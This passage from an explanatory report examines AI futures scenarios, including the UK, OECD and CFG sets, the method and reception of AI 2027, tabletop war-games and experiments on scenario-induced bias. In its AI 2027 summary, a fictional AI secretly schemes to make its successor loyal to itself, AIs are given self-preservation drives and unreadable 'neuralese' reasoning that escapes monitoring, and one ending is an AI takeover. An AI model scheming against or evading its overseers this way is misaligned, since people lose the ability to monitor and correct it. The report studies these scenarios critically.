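| Robots | Mostly in controlled settings | Hardware and a lack of data still held them back in June, according to the Government Office for Science |

The software figures are closer than they look, because the OECD's two days are 48 hours of work.

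"Progress Slows" is therefore a fairly good description of AI in late 2026, even though the scenario is set in mid-2030. An official who chose it as a cautious assumption for 2030 would be planning for almost no further progress in software or mathematics.

AI is already better at mathematics than the "Forgetful AI" scenario describes, but it still needs supervision and learns poorly on the job, as in the scenario. If that pattern persists, "Forgetful AI" may be a better guide to the next few years than any of the four main scenarios.

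### Other ways to build a set

Some teams have used fewer factors than the British, and others more. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) draws on the views of corporate strategy chiefs and other experts. It uses only two factors, advances in AI and trends in workers' skills, which form a grid with four futures for 2030. A grid is easy to remember, and the team does not have to choose between combinations because all four are included. But it leaves no room for a third factor, such as whether two companies or dozens control the best AI, which varies among the British scenarios.

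*The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), presents five scenarios ranging from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion, with two endings for each. CFG started with 25 factors, kept nine, and turned each of the nine into a yes-or-no question. One question is whether AI can speed up the whole process of AI research at least threefold. Another is whether the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of its leading Chinese rival.

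Questions like these are easier to check later than the British scores because they have definite thresholds. But results on the same side of a threshold get the same answer, however much they differ. On CFG's question about AI research, the 1.7-fold speed-up estimated for Anthropic in October 2026 counts as a no, the same answer as if AI had contributed nothing.

The choice of factors matters as much as the choice of thresholds. CFG dropped job losses as a factor because it thought they depended largely on how autonomous AI became. The British office treated them as a separate uncertainty and wrote two scenarios with equally capable AI but very different effects on employment. CFG's choice makes sense for scenarios concerned mainly with arms races, treaties and loss of control, but the British scenarios would be more useful to readers interested in jobs.

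Nine yes-or-no questions give 2⁹ = 512 combinations, and CFG explains four rules that it used to discard some of them:

- It ruled out an all-out race between the American and Chinese governments unless AI could greatly speed up AI research, since neither would otherwise see enough at stake.
- It ruled out a developer with a year's lead over everyone else when America's lead over China was less than a year, unless there was an international agreement on AI safety.
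- If AI could not greatly speed up AI research, it set aside futures in which nobody knew how to align very advanced systems, because the problem would be less urgent.
- It included powerful models that anyone can download only in futures where people misuse them on a large scale.

If each rule removes the combinations it describes, 210 of the 512 remain. CFG then grouped the remaining combinations into about ten types of future and chose from those. The team therefore did most of the narrowing by judging which differences mattered, not by logic.

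The rules also contain judgements. The one about a developer with a year's lead works only if that developer is American. If it were Chinese, America would be behind, so America's lead would be less than a year and there would be no contradiction. CFG also excluded the case of harmless open models, "not because it is unlikely", but because misuse matters more to policymakers. The set is therefore not evidence that open models lead to disaster.

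### The dispute over probabilities

Hobbs and colleagues, writing for the OECD, declined to say how likely their scenarios were because they thought the future too uncertain. Britain's Government Office for Science also declined, saying this was outside the scope of its work. Climate scientists had argued over whether to estimate the likelihood of their own scenarios a quarter of a century earlier.

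In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100, without saying that any was more likely than the others. The following year it used them to project warming of between 1.4 and 5.8 °C by the end of the century. Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford University, objected in the journal *Nature* that policymakers needed to know how likely the top of that range was. He argued that if the people who had built the scenarios did not estimate this, policymakers would make their own estimates, which would probably be worse.

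Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, who helped write the scenarios, replied that emissions depend on human choices. Scientists can estimate the probability of some natural events by counting how often they happen, but they can't do this for the twenty-first century because it happens only once. Grübler and Nakićenović feared that assigning probabilities to the scenarios would make expert opinion look like science and encourage people to dismiss the uncertainty.

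The British set shows why Schneider was worried. Suppose a safeguard costs £1 billion and would prevent £4 billion of damage, but only in Take-Off, so it is worth buying if the chance of Take-Off is above 25%. An official with no other information might treat the five scenarios as equally likely, which gives Take-Off a 20% chance, and reject the safeguard. A colleague might instead treat the three speeds of progress as equally likely. This gives Take-Off a 33% chance, because it is the only scenario with the fastest speed, and the colleague would buy the safeguard. The office wrote two scenarios for each of the slower speeds to show different consequences, not to suggest that those speeds were more likely, but the number of scenarios can still change the decision.

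Users have begun to decide for themselves how much weight to give each scenario. When Britain's health department adapted the set, it assumed that AI would be highly capable and used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. That may well be sensible, but it treats the two slower futures as safe to ignore.

The authors do express views about likelihood, but in words rather than numbers. Hobbs and colleagues argue against "Progress Stalls" because they think algorithms are likely to improve further before 2030. The Government Office for Science expects a few companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI, which counts against "Open Frontier", where many compete. Readers have to search for these opinions and work out how strong they are, whereas numerical probabilities would be easier to find and criticise.

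Grübler and Nakićenović's argument against assigning probabilities is stronger for complete scenarios. Since the real future could mix several of the British scenarios, it is unclear what their probabilities would refer to or why they should add up to 100%. The scenarios also leave out any new action by the British government, much as the IPCC's left out new climate policies. A probability for Transformation Economy would therefore be the probability that unemployment rises to recession levels and the government takes no new action in response. The office called such inaction implausible in its 2023 work.

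These problems largely disappear if the probabilities apply only to capability. AI will have reached some level of capability by 2030, the three speeds of progress in the British scenarios cover most of the range, and the British government has little influence over which one occurs. The LEAP panel has made forecasts of this kind for slow, moderate and rapid progress. The OECD could do the same for its four speeds if it first drew clear boundaries between them.

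Experts badly underestimated AI in 2022, so their answers would be rough, and a range would be more honest than a single figure. A range would still help the official decide on the safeguard. If experts put the probability of Take-Off at between 10% and 30%, the decision would be close, which neither of the equal weightings showed. A low figure would not be a reason to ignore Take-Off, because even at 10%, the £1 billion safeguard would be worth buying if it prevented more than £10 billion of damage.

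## Stories written step by step and informed by role-play

A team that writes five futures can usually give each only a few pages. Some forecasters prefer to describe a single future at length, with dates and numbers, because they expect to learn from the detail. Daniel Kokotajlo tried this nearly four years before *AI 2027*.

### One year at a time

For *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo (2021) wrote a history of 2022, treated it as though it had happened, then wrote a history of 2023 that followed from it, and continued this way to 2026. The story began at an online workshop run by AI Impacts, a small think tank that forecasts AI. In *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, an interview by the journalist Jasmine Sun, Kokotajlo recalled that many other participants had treated the task as fiction, inventing a character and describing a day in that person's life. He wanted a dated sequence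 of events, and he worked on it roughly half-time for two months.

Novelists often know the ending and arrange events to reach it. Kokotajlo wrote forwards because real events have no ending to serve. In terms of probability, his procedure splits one very hard question into several easier ones. The chance of the whole story is

P(2022) × P(2023 | 2022) × P(2024 | 2022 and 2023) × …

The bar means "given", so each factor is the chance of one year's events if everything earlier in the story has happened. Someone writing about 2024 can take the story's 2023 as given and think only about what would come next.

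Choosing the most likely next step each time does not always produce the most likely story. Suppose there is a 60% chance that governments leave AI companies alone next year and a 40% chance that they regulate them. If governments leave the companies alone, three outcomes are equally likely, so each has an overall chance of 20%. If governments regulate, one outcome is 90% likely, which gives it an overall chance of 36%. A writer who works forwards will choose no regulation and finish with a 20% story, without considering the 36% one. Kokotajlo wanted a story for which he knew of no equally detailed and clearly more plausible rival, and working forwards can't guarantee that. Writing the whole story a second time helps, because the writer then knows where each early choice leads.

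Kokotajlo admitted that he had made up much of the story. At several points he found what he had written implausible but could think of nothing better, so he moved on. He expected events to diverge from the story quickly. He wrote that anyone who saw this as a sign of poor judgement should produce their own story, written in 2021, that was as detailed and more accurate.

Writing year by year also gave Kokotajlo ideas. Having imagined a world in which huge numbers of people talked to chatbots, he had to consider what would happen when they asked the chatbots about their feelings. Companies might train the chatbots to give dull, approved answers, and users might then demand more personality. He told Sun that he wouldn't have thought of this otherwise.

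The published version of *What 2026 looks like* stops at 2026. Kokotajlo later explained in a comment that AI takes over in his unfinished draft of 2027, and that he put the earlier years online first because he found the takeover difficult and confusing to write about. His median at the time was around 2029. He suspected that many readers who expected such events to be more than 20 years away had found the story about right without noticing where it was heading. A reader's agreement with the early chapters of a story like this is therefore weak evidence that they accept the forecast behind it.

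### How the method grew into *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that the two stories used a very similar method. The second took far more work, with about five people working full-time for more than half a year.

The AI Futures Project wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then the next, and so on until the story reached an ending. The team then scrapped the draft and started again. According to Sun's interview, when the team reached the stranger parts of 2027, they would pause, run several role-play exercises and look for ideas in what the players had done. They considered using one exercise as the plot but decided to write their own. In December 2024 they sent a draft to reviewers, and more than 100 people left comments. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote the text several times to make it more engaging.

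Some of the reviewers worked in Washington, at think tanks or for members of Congress, and the authors asked them about politics, but the political predictions remained uncertain. In an early draft, the authors assumed that SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, would succeed, but it failed. In the published story, Vice President JD Vance wins the 2028 election, although Kokotajlo told Sun that the authors weren't even confident Vance would run.

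While writing the story, the team prepared five research supplements, on computing power, timelines, the speed of progress once coding is fully automated, the goals AIs might acquire, and security. Kokotajlo has since explained that these affected the plot to different degrees. The team imported the computing figures directly. They gave their AIs a drive for influence and self-preservation because of early work on AI goals, while the security research mostly confirmed that the leading model was likely to be stolen.

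The authors wrote the first ending without aiming for a particular conclusion, and it ended in disaster. They then wrote a more hopeful ending that branches off from the same point. A note to the story explains that this was harder and took several attempts because they were now trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult situation. In 2021, Kokotajlo had avoided working backward from a chosen outcome in this way. The AI Futures Project therefore has a weaker basis for offering the hopeful ending as a prediction, and having two endings does not mean they are equally likely.

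In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses each generation of its AI to speed up research on the next. China, which is short of chips, begins to merge its AI companies' research in mid-2026 and steals OpenBrain's Agent-2 model in February 2027. OpenBrain has Agent-3, a superhuman coder, by March and Agent-4 by September. Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human and is secretly planning to make its successor loyal to itself instead of to the company. Researchers find signs of this, a whistleblower leaks their memo in October, and a committee of managers and officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while China is only two months behind. In one ending, the committee keeps using it, AI becomes superintelligent by December, and eventually everyone dies. In the other, the company slows down, switches to AIs whose reasoning people can read, and keeps control.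 The Chinese government then gives way to pro-democracy protests, the United States effectively controls a world government, and people settle the solar system.

### Where the year 2027 came from

Kokotajlo says the story's date came before the timelines model that accompanied it. The team initially set AGI in 2027 because that was his median, which he had based on arguments about how much developers could gain by training AIs to act independently and on a very crude version of what later became one half of the model. Many readers assumed that the model had produced the date because the story came with it. Alexander encouraged this view in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, where he wrote that the supplements turned a "cool story" into a "research-backed debate contribution".

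The authors developed the full model while they were writing. The modelling and some new evidence then moved Kokotajlo's median to 2028. The team considered shifting the story by about a year, but this would have taken a lot of work and changed few of its implications. Kokotajlo said they would have rewritten it if the model had made 2027 look implausible. So 2027 was originally his median and became a mode only when he changed his mind. Alexander's launch post on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

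The model was therefore a loose check on the date. The authors would have changed the story only if the model's results had ruled out 2027, or nearly so, which was unlikely given how widely those results were spread. This does not make 2027 a bad guess, but a reader's trust in the model should affect their confidence in the date less than it might seem.

One author of *AI 2027* called the scenario "roughly my 80th percentile aggressiveness prediction" in a comment on the blog post *My AI Predictions for 2027*, meaning that the author saw about an 80% chance of slower progress than in the story. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, explains how 2027 can still be the most likely year. Such a story leaves out surprises, such as wars and new laws, which can slow AI down more than they can speed it up. The review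 put the median at around 2030 or 2031, although it accepted loss of human control at the end of 2027 as the most likely single story.

The pace within the year is equally uncertain. In the scenario, the AIs go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at everything during 2027. The AI Futures Project described this pace as roughly its median guess, but thought the change could plausibly happen up to about five times faster or slower, which means it could take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

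A title with a year in it conveys none of this. Kokotajlo later thought *What Superintelligence Looks Like* would have been a better title.

### How a tabletop exercise runs

The AI Futures Project's own exercise, described on its *About Us* page, takes four hours and works for 8 to 14 people. It starts in the story's April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen the model and is running its own copy. The group chose this moment because it was the last one in the story that felt anything like a robust prediction. After that, governments would start to consider extreme measures, and the outcome would depend on their choices.

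The group has run the exercise more than 30 times. Players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. Most games end with superintelligence. Cyberattacks always occur, Taiwan is sometimes invaded, and a few games have escalated into a third world war. In some games, governments fail to react and leave power with the leading company.

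None of this helps to predict when superintelligence will arrive, because the players start in 2027 with a superhuman coder already built. The exercises are better at revealing options that the organisers have overlooked. In one game, players asked their AIs to build a reliable lie detector for humans. Kokotajlo told Sun that this changed everything. American and Chinese leaders negotiating a treaty could now test each other's officials every day for plans to cheat, which made a seemingly impossible agreement feasible. The president also used it to test the loyalty of subordinates, and many failed, which led to a coup and a countercoup. A single author might have thought of the lie detector, but would have been less likely to work out how several people with conflicting aims would use it.

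### What 43 games of Intelligence Rising found

The most detailed published account of such exercises concerns a different game, Intelligence Rising. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, report on 43 games and almost 200 hours of play between September 2020 and July 2024. Most games had 8 to 12 players. A turn works like this:

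1. Four teams, two playing governments and two playing technology companies, each choose up to two policy actions of any kind and decide how to divide their AI research effort. They don't know what the others have chosen, and they can keep their own choices secret.
2. A facilitator works out what happens when all these actions take place at once. The facilitator uses each team's budget and its scores for soft power, military power and cyber power, along with a good deal of personal judgement.
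3. Research moves the teams up a ladder of technologies. At the top is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.
4. When a team builds that AI, a roll of the dice usually helps to decide whether it is safe.

Several teams often reach the top on the final turn. Each then rolls separately, and the story ends badly if any of their AIs is unsafe. If each AI had an 80% chance of being safe, the chance of a good ending would be 80% with one team but only about 51% (0.8³) with three. The game's rules therefore make races more dangerous before anyone has played.

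Gruetzemacher and colleagues list twelve recurring patterns. For many of them, the rules had made the behaviour likely:

| What often happened | Rule that encouraged it |
|---|---|
| Governments reacted late to new AI | Companies race ahead unless governments act first |
| Teams hacked their rivals and stole research | Every team has a cyber-power score |
| Teams broke agreements while criticising others in public | Teams can act in secret |
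| Companies competed for top researchers | More research capacity brings faster progress |
| Several teams built the most advanced AI together | Any company can build on a published breakthrough |

Gruetzemacher and colleagues openly explain that they designed the game so that companies would outpace passive governments, and partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risk. The study reports the reflections of three facilitators, who also helped create the game and write the paper. They completed written records for only 17 of the 43 games. The five games played at conferences were all at effective altruism conferences, and many members of that movement work on AI risk.

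The behaviour that the rules did not dictate is more interesting. Players who took strong action on AI safety early in a game sometimes lost interest and turned to other goals. Companies told governments how important safety was but often gave it low priority internally. Negotiations in the last few minutes usually failed, and when teams signed a hasty agreement, someone often broke it. The losing side in a race often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Taiwan came up frequently but seldom decided the outcome.

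The facilitators became much more worried about war over AI as the games went on, and came to believe that a good outcome often requires an agreement guaranteeing the independence of both democratic and non-democratic governments. These are useful hypotheses for anyone drafting a treaty, but the AI Futures Project's exercises provide little independent support for them, because the two games start from similar assumptions and attract similar people.

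### Green's experiments on predicting decisions

Testing whether role-play predicts what people actually do requires conflicts with known outcomes. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) compared role-play with two other methods on six such conflicts. Game theorists, who study conflicts mathematically, and students using only their own judgement chose the decision they thought most likely from a list, as *Role Play Works* explains. Other students acted out the dispute, and their decision served as the forecast.

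Role-play was the most accurate method, so Kesten Green checked whether the choice of conflicts had been unfair to the game theorists. Green (2004), in *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement*, added three conflicts of the types they preferred. The results for eight conflicts, five of them from the earlier research, were:

| Method | Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
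| Students using unaided judgement | 357 | 32% |
| Game theorists | 102 | 31% |
| Students role-playing the conflict | 105 | 62% |

*Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (Green, 2021) reports that game theorists, and other experts relying on unaided judgement, forecast decisions no better than chance. Experts who systematically compared each conflict with similar past ones did better and were right 45% of the time. According to the thesis's abstract, expertise itself made no apparent difference to accuracy, although the experts Green asked had expected otherwise.

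Earlier evidence points to the same conclusion. In *Assessing Game Theory Role Playing and Unaided Judgment* (2020), which covers five actual situations, 56% of 143 role-play predictions were correct, compared with 16% of 172 predictions by unaided experts. *Assessing Game Theory* (2012), a commentary on Green's first study, notes that forecasting research seldom finds improvements this large.

The advantage is far too large to be explained by chance differences in who took part, but eight conflicts are a small sample of possible conflicts. The method also works best when two parties in conflict respond to a large change. Advanced AI would be a large change, but *AI 2027* involves at least two governments, several companies and the AIs.

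These experiments are still the best reason to take tabletop exercises seriously, and they offer lessons for both running the games and using the results. Gruetzemacher and colleagues believe that expert players make their games more realistic. If Green is right, expert players may not make the games more accurate, and organisers could run many more of them with students. Green gained accuracy by taking the outcome of the role-play as the forecast. *AI 2027* uses its games as a source of ideas instead. Its writers considered using the outcomes as forecasts but chose to judge for themselves what was likely. That may have been wise, since a four-hour game can go in silly directions, but Green's figures therefore do not apply to their story.

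Even faithful role-play would not let a forecaster predict very far into the future. Green's participants predicted one decision at a time, in situations that real people had faced. If a story depends on five decisions in a row, and the forecaster has an independent 62% chance of getting each one right, the chance of getting all five right is about 9%. That is still low, though much better than the 0.3% for unaided judgement. Players also have to act for AIs more capable than themselves, and no experiment has tested whether a student can predict what such an AI would do.

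### The charge that the story hides human choices

Some critics of *AI 2027* object more to its form than to its forecast. In Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, the writer Jessica Dai discussed it with Saffron Huang, who studies the effects of AI on society at Anthropic. Huang argued that events in the story just happen to people. The United States, China and the public each behave like a single character, and companies replace their workers as soon as AI is good enough, as if nobody had to decide to do it. The fate of humanity depends on whether a committee votes 6–4 or 4–6. Huang thought this could leave readers feeling helpless, and mentioned a friend in AI safety who had found it depressing. She would have liked the scenario to show where people could change the outcome, and to be published together with its policy recommendations.

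The text of *AI 2027* partly supports Huang. In February 2027 the president decides not to nationalise OpenBrain. In August China is interested in an arms-control treaty, but its approaches to American diplomats lead nowhere. Either choice could have gone differently, but each gets only a sentence or two. The authors knew how much such choices mattered because they had watched players make them, and they report that every exercise turned out differently. Huang also noticed that players see the consequences of their own actions, while readers see only one sequence of events.

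But the story identifies at least one choice that people in the industry could make differently. In March 2027, OpenBrain lets its AIs think in "neuralese", long strings of numbers that humans can't read, because this makes them more capable. In the hopeful ending, the company returns to English so that it can monitor them. Alexander wrote for Astral Codex Ten that he hoped researchers facing this choice would remember the story. The example is clear, but it is most useful to the few people who build such systems.

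Dai and Huang also thought that the authors used their credentials to give the scenario authority. The introduction mentions Kokotajlo's place on *Time* magazine's list of influential people in AI and Eli Lifland's first place on a forecasting leaderboard. Dai pointed out that people who make many predictions will get some right, and can later argue that those were the ones that mattered. Huang complained that the authors sent mixed signals by presenting themselves as excellent forecasters who had done serious research, then saying that they weren't attached to this particular scenario. She asked why they would focus readers' attention on one scenario if the range of possible outcomes is so wide.

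Ben Recht, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made the broader objection, as Sun summarises it, that forecasts and expert surveys mix evidence with advocacy because their producers frame them to advance a goal. This is a good reason to ask who wrote a scenario and why. It does not help to decide whether the scenario is right, since the same objection applies equally to a company's prediction of a smooth and profitable future.

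The complaint about credentials is fair for the late chapters, because a good record of predicting test scores is little evidence that someone can predict the behaviour of a superintelligence. The scenario more or less admits this in boxes beside the story that warn of growing uncertainty. But the narrator sounds equally sure before and after those warnings, so a reader who skips the boxes will miss the change.

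### The case for writing it down anyway

Kokotajlo accepted part of the criticism, telling Sun that some readers did overestimate the authors' confidence. He proposed publishing more stories, so that readers could compare many branches and nobody would mistake one of them for the future. So far this has worked poorly. The group's contest for alternative scenarios drew about 15 entries, most of very low quality. Others have written alternatives outside the contest. Lunt, who thought the original was "way off", wrote *My AI Predictions for 2027* to register different predictions before gloating about them.

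Kokotajlo was more troubled by the idea that the story could help bring about what it describes. One of Gordon and Helmer's panellists had raised the same problem in 1964. Kokotajlo worried that AI companies would cite *AI 2027* to raise money, or to justify cutting corners on safety because China was close behind. He answered that companies would find another justification without it, and that the public has to hear about a danger before it can do anything to avoid it. The first claim is plausible, but he offered no evidence for it. The second is a good argument for warning people, though it doesn't show that a story with specific dates is the best kind of warning.

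The stronger argument for the form is that writing out the steps makes vague optimism and vague pessimism harder to hold. While writing an earlier, unpublished scenario at OpenAI, Kokotajlo realised that companies falling behind in a race would have a new reason to demand safety rules, because these would slow the leader. The idea reappears in *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain's rivals call for immediate regulation in July 2027. Kokotajlo would particularly like optimists to write out the steps too. He complained that essays by the heads of AI companies tend to describe the benefits of advanced AI without explaining how anyone will make it safe or who will control it.

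Detail also makes disagreements easier to resolve. If two people each write a three-page scenario with dates, they can compare the two and find the month when their forecasts diverge. They may agree about everything until 2028, when one expects an explosion in AI research and the other expects steady economic growth. They then know which developments to watch for.

Dai doubted that this would work in practice. If an event predicted for November 2025 failed to happen, she expected the authors to reply that the general trend still held. *AI 2027* makes that reply possible because it rarely separates the claims its authors would defend from the details they picked to keep the story moving. One exception is a footnote about how the Pentagon pays OpenBrain, which says that the authors are not at all confident in the arrangement and chose it to be concrete. Publishing the story with a list of the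 20 or so claims that would count against it if they failed would have answered much of Dai's complaint and taken little work.

In a few places the authors did commit themselves in this way. For example, they wrote that if the first AIs to automate AI research still reason mostly in honest, readable English, people will notice much more easily when an AI has the wrong goals, and the story should have been "importantly different and more optimistic".

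## What experiments show about scenarios and judgement

Writing out a future in detail can expose gaps in an argument, but each added detail lowers the chance that the whole story will come true. If a story has 20 steps, each 90% likely given that all the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole sequence is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The chance that every step so far has happened drops below one half at the seventh step. For the full story to have even odds, each step would need to be nearly 97% likely.

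Each step added to a scenario multiplies its probability by a number no greater than 1, so "A and B" can never be more likely than A alone. A scenario in which China steals an AI model and the United States responds with a cyberattack can't be more likely than one in which China steals the model, whatever happens next.

The 12% is only the chance of reaching the ending by that exact route. Suppose the story ends with superintelligence by 2030, and superintelligence would also arrive by then in a third of the futures where some step of the story fails. The total probability of superintelligence by 2030 is then 0.12 + 0.88 × ⅓, or about 41%, so a critic would be wrong to multiply the steps together and conclude that it is 12%. Psychologists have studied a different mistake since the 1970s, in which readers conclude that a whole story is likely because they find every step convincing.

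### Forecasters who found the longer story likelier

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that Russia would invade Poland and the two superpowers would suspend relations. The second event requires the first, so it cannot be more likely, yet the second group gave a probability more than three times as high.

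Tversky and Kahneman call this error the conjunction fallacy. They found it in a second question to the forecasters, about oil, and in a question about floods that they put to Canadian students. The figures are geometric means:

| Outcome alone | Estimate | Outcome with a cause | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet relations suspended | 0.14% | Russia invades Poland and relations suspended | 0.47% |
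| US oil consumption falls 30% | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically and consumption falls 30% | 0.36% |
| Flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | 2.2% | Californian earthquake causes a flood that drowns over 1,000 people | 3.1% |

Their explanation is that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has happened than to judge the chance of both. If an invasion had a 1% chance and would lead to a diplomatic break 40% of the time, the chance of both would be 0.4%. But people think of the 40% figure, which raises their estimate of the chance of both.

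The forecasters have a partial defence, because each saw only one version of the question and so none gave two contradictory answers. Someone asked only about a diplomatic break might not have thought of Poland, and might have given a higher figure if reminded of it. If so, the scenario supplied a useful idea and the 0.14% was too low. The experiment shows that the two groups' averages were inconsistent, but not which was closer to the truth.

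This defence doesn't work when people see both statements together. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students whether a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55, and 58% chose the second. When the heart attack and the age described two unrelated men, the share fell to 29%. The error was much more common when one detail seemed to explain the other, and a good scenario writer tries to link details in this way.

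The forum post *Burdensome Details* applies the result to stories about the future in which some development involving China leads to an arms race. It advises readers to stop at each detail and ask how the author could know it. That is a sensible way to read *AI 2027*, although its authors never claimed to know many of its details.

Tversky and Kahneman also warned that scenarios favour outcomes that need a series of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, over outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the plan failing. Lifland's example of rare monthly events shows the same bias, since a story that always takes the most likely step leaves out all of those events.

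They thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome was feasible and help set limits on its probability. But they objected to using a scenario as the main tool for estimating how likely something is.

### Imagining an event and then expecting it

Imagining a scenario can make it seem more likely. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports an experiment with 97 undergraduates before the 1976 American presidential election. Students who had imagined Jimmy Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than students who had imagined Gerald Ford winning. Carroll attributed this to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. Imagining an event makes it come to mind more easily but provides no new evidence that it will happen.

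The psychologist Philip Tetlock found a larger effect among experts. For his book *Expert Political Judgment*, he collected experts' political and economic forecasts over almost 20 years, and gave some of the experts scenario exercises about the possible break-up of Canada and the future of Japan's economy. In the Canadian exercise, experts first gave probabilities for the basic outcomes, which added up to 1, as they should. They then considered more specific possibilities, with different election results, referendums and economic conditions. According to Jason Collins's review, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, the probabilities now added up to 1.58 on average.

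The effect was strongest among the experts Tetlock calls "foxes", who draw on many ideas and readily change their minds. Their probabilities added up to 2.09. Foxes had otherwise been better forecasters than "hedgehogs", who interpret everything through one big theory, but hedgehogs tended to dismiss the unfamiliar scenarios. In *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter summary, LeCompte reports that more detailed scenarios made the problem worse. The effect was also greater for experts than for non-specialists, and for scenarios of change than for those in which things stayed the same.

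Scaling the probabilities back down until they add up to 1 doesn't correct the distortion. Suppose an expert starts with an 80% chance that Canada survives and a 20% chance that it breaks up. After imagining several kinds of break-up, the expert keeps survival at 80% but raises break-up to 78%. Dividing both by 1.58 gives 51% and 49%, so the chance of a break-up has more than doubled although the expert has learned nothing about Canada. Collins reports that after such an adjustment the foxes forecast no better than the hedgehogs.

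The economist Bryan Caplan concludes in *Mind Wide Open* that people can easily become too open-minded. That is fair for Tetlock's exercises, in which experts raised the probability of events that then didn't happen. But an exercise that makes change seem likelier will always look bad when little changes, and in this case Canada stayed together. Experts and superforecasters badly underestimated AI progress in 2022, so a scenario exercise that raised their estimates then might have improved their forecasts, though for the wrong reason. Tetlock's result is therefore better evidence that scenarios distort probabilities than that they would make AI forecasts less accurate.

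Anyone who wants experts to estimate the chances of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress should ask for these estimates before the experts work through the scenarios, and again afterwards. If the estimates shift a lot with no new evidence, the scenarios themselves may have swayed the experts.

### Experiments in which scenarios helped

Business schools teach scenario planning partly to reduce overconfidence. Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple Scenario Development*, suggested that it works by using one bias to offset another. If a vivid story makes an unfamiliar future seem more likely than it should, a manager who was too sure of a different future may become less sure of it, and so reach a more reasonable level of confidence.

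Paul Schoemaker tested how scenarios affect judgement by asking MBA students to estimate quantities such as a company's profit margin or market share and to give a range around each estimate. The students gave wider ranges after using scenarios. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues point out in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2014) that Schoemaker had no control group. They contrast his result with a controlled 1996 experiment, in which psychology students became more confident in their forecasts for the next five decades after seeing one or more scenarios.

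Schoemaker also found that the method can backfire. People who had to give reasons for extreme outcomes sometimes narrowed their ranges because they didn't believe their own reasons, according to a note to the later article *Scenario Planning*. A far-fetched scenario may therefore make people more certain that nothing unusual will happen.

Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000), in *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios*, noticed a pattern in the conflicting results: people had written their own scenarios in the studies where confidence fell, and researchers had supplied them in the studies where it rose. If the pattern holds for AI, writing a scenario would make its author less certain about the future, while reading it would make the audience more certain. But the pattern comes from only a handful of studies, which also differed in other ways. Lower confidence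 also didn't reliably mean greater accuracy. Across four earlier studies, using several scenarios improved accuracy in one, reduced it in another and made no difference in two.

People can also ignore scenarios they wrote themselves. Newby-Clark and colleagues asked students to write a best-case, worst-case or realistic account of how they would finish an assignment, and then to predict when they would finish. Those who wrote worst cases described many more problems, but their predictions were about as optimistic as everyone else's. On average, students expected to finish more than a day before the deadline and finished right on it. They dismissed their worst cases as implausible. People did take pessimistic scenarios into account when predicting someone else's finishing time. By analogy, AI companies that write pessimistic scenarios about their own projects may take them less seriously than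 outsiders would, though nobody has tested this.

Scenarios seem to help more reliably with choices. In an experiment with 252 graduate management students, *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) found that scenario planning reduced framing bias and improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did. Framing bias is the tendency to choose differently when someone describes the same options in different words, for example as lives saved instead of lives lost. According to Phadnis and colleagues, the students rated the quality of their own decisions, so the improvement in quality may partly reflect how satisfied they felt.

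The strongest evidence that training in scenarios can improve forecasts comes from a tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues randomly assigned participants to no training, scenario training or probability training (*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, 2014). Each course lasted about 45 minutes. Scenario training taught people to imagine more possibilities and use decision trees. Probability training taught them to start from the frequency of similar past events, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence.

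Both kinds of training improved accuracy in the first year, and probability training helped more. The table shows average scores, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2 (as wrong as possible), for forecasts made in the first and last weeks of each question:

| Training | Alone, first week | Alone, last week | In teams, first week | In teams, last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
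| Scenario | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Probability | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

Scenario training helped teams most at the start, when they had the least information. By the last week, teams with this training scored slightly worse than teams with none. The course also included warnings about errors that Tetlock, one of the researchers, had found, such as expecting too much change and giving alternatives probabilities that add up to more than 1. The result therefore supports combining scenarios with lessons in probability, but does not show that reading a scenario helps. The questions stayed open for an average of about three months, so the result is weak evidence about forecasts of AI in 2030.

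### How one scenario sways experts

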